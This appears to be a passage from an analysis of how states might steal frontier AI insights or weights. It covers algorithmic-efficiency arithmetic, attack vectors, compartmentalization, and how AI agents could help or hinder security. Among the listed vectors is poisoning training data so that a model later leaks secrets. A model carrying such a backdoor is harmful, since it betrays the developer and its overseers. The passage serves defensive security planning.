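A stolen model goes out of date, but knowing how to build one can help with every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

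Stolen insights would also let a state do more with scarce chips. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. By stealing current methods, a state that was a year behind could therefore do with 16,000 chips roughly what would otherwise take 45,000. It would still need data and engineers who could use the stolen methods. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other people discover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate what any particular theft would be worth.

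They list 44 attack vectors, most of them from RAND's earlier list for weights. Six are new:

- getting an employee to reveal insights in conversation
- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

Overhearing a meeting may be enough to steal an idea, but it does little to help someone move terabytes of weights. The 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025 worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff.

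RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing projects so that few people know any important technique in full. Against state-level attackers, this could require separate facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communications. RAND expects these measures to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers have to talk to each other, whereas weights are a file that a developer can lock up.

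AI labor could make secret techniques easier or harder to protect. Agents can sort documents by sensitivity and remove access that people don't use. If agents do more of the research, fewer employees need to know each technique. But security staff at frontier companies told RAND that internal AI tools might show employees material from projects they aren't cleared for. For instance, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might suggest a secret technique to anyone who asks about a related problem. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting each assistant to what its user is allowed to see, but that would make the assistant less helpful.

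### Dividing security labor among the three

These routes affect each other, so a developer can't rank them just once. If better detection of distillation widened China's lag from four months to eight, the value of stealing weights would rise from 8 to 32 by the rough formula. Blocking distillation is still worthwhile, but it gives the state a stronger reason to steal weights, so a developer should strengthen its protection of weights at the same time.

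| Situation | What the state would most want | Where extra AI labor would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is narrow and the best model is on sale | Cheap copies of the model's skills | Watching customer accounts for distillation |
| The developer is using a much stronger model privately | The weights | Securing the systems that hold that model and reducing the data that must leave them |
| The state has good researchers but few chips | Insights that make its chips go further | Limiting access to code and documents, including access by AI agents |
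| The model speeds up research and the state has many chips | The weights first, then the insights behind them | Protecting both, with the weights first because a thief can use them at once |

A developer could move from the first row of the table to the last within a single training run. It can test its new model before outsiders know the model exists, so it would be the first to learn that its lead had widened. AI agents could then switch within a day from watching accounts to checking the systems around the weights, but the hardware that caps outgoing data would have to be installed already.
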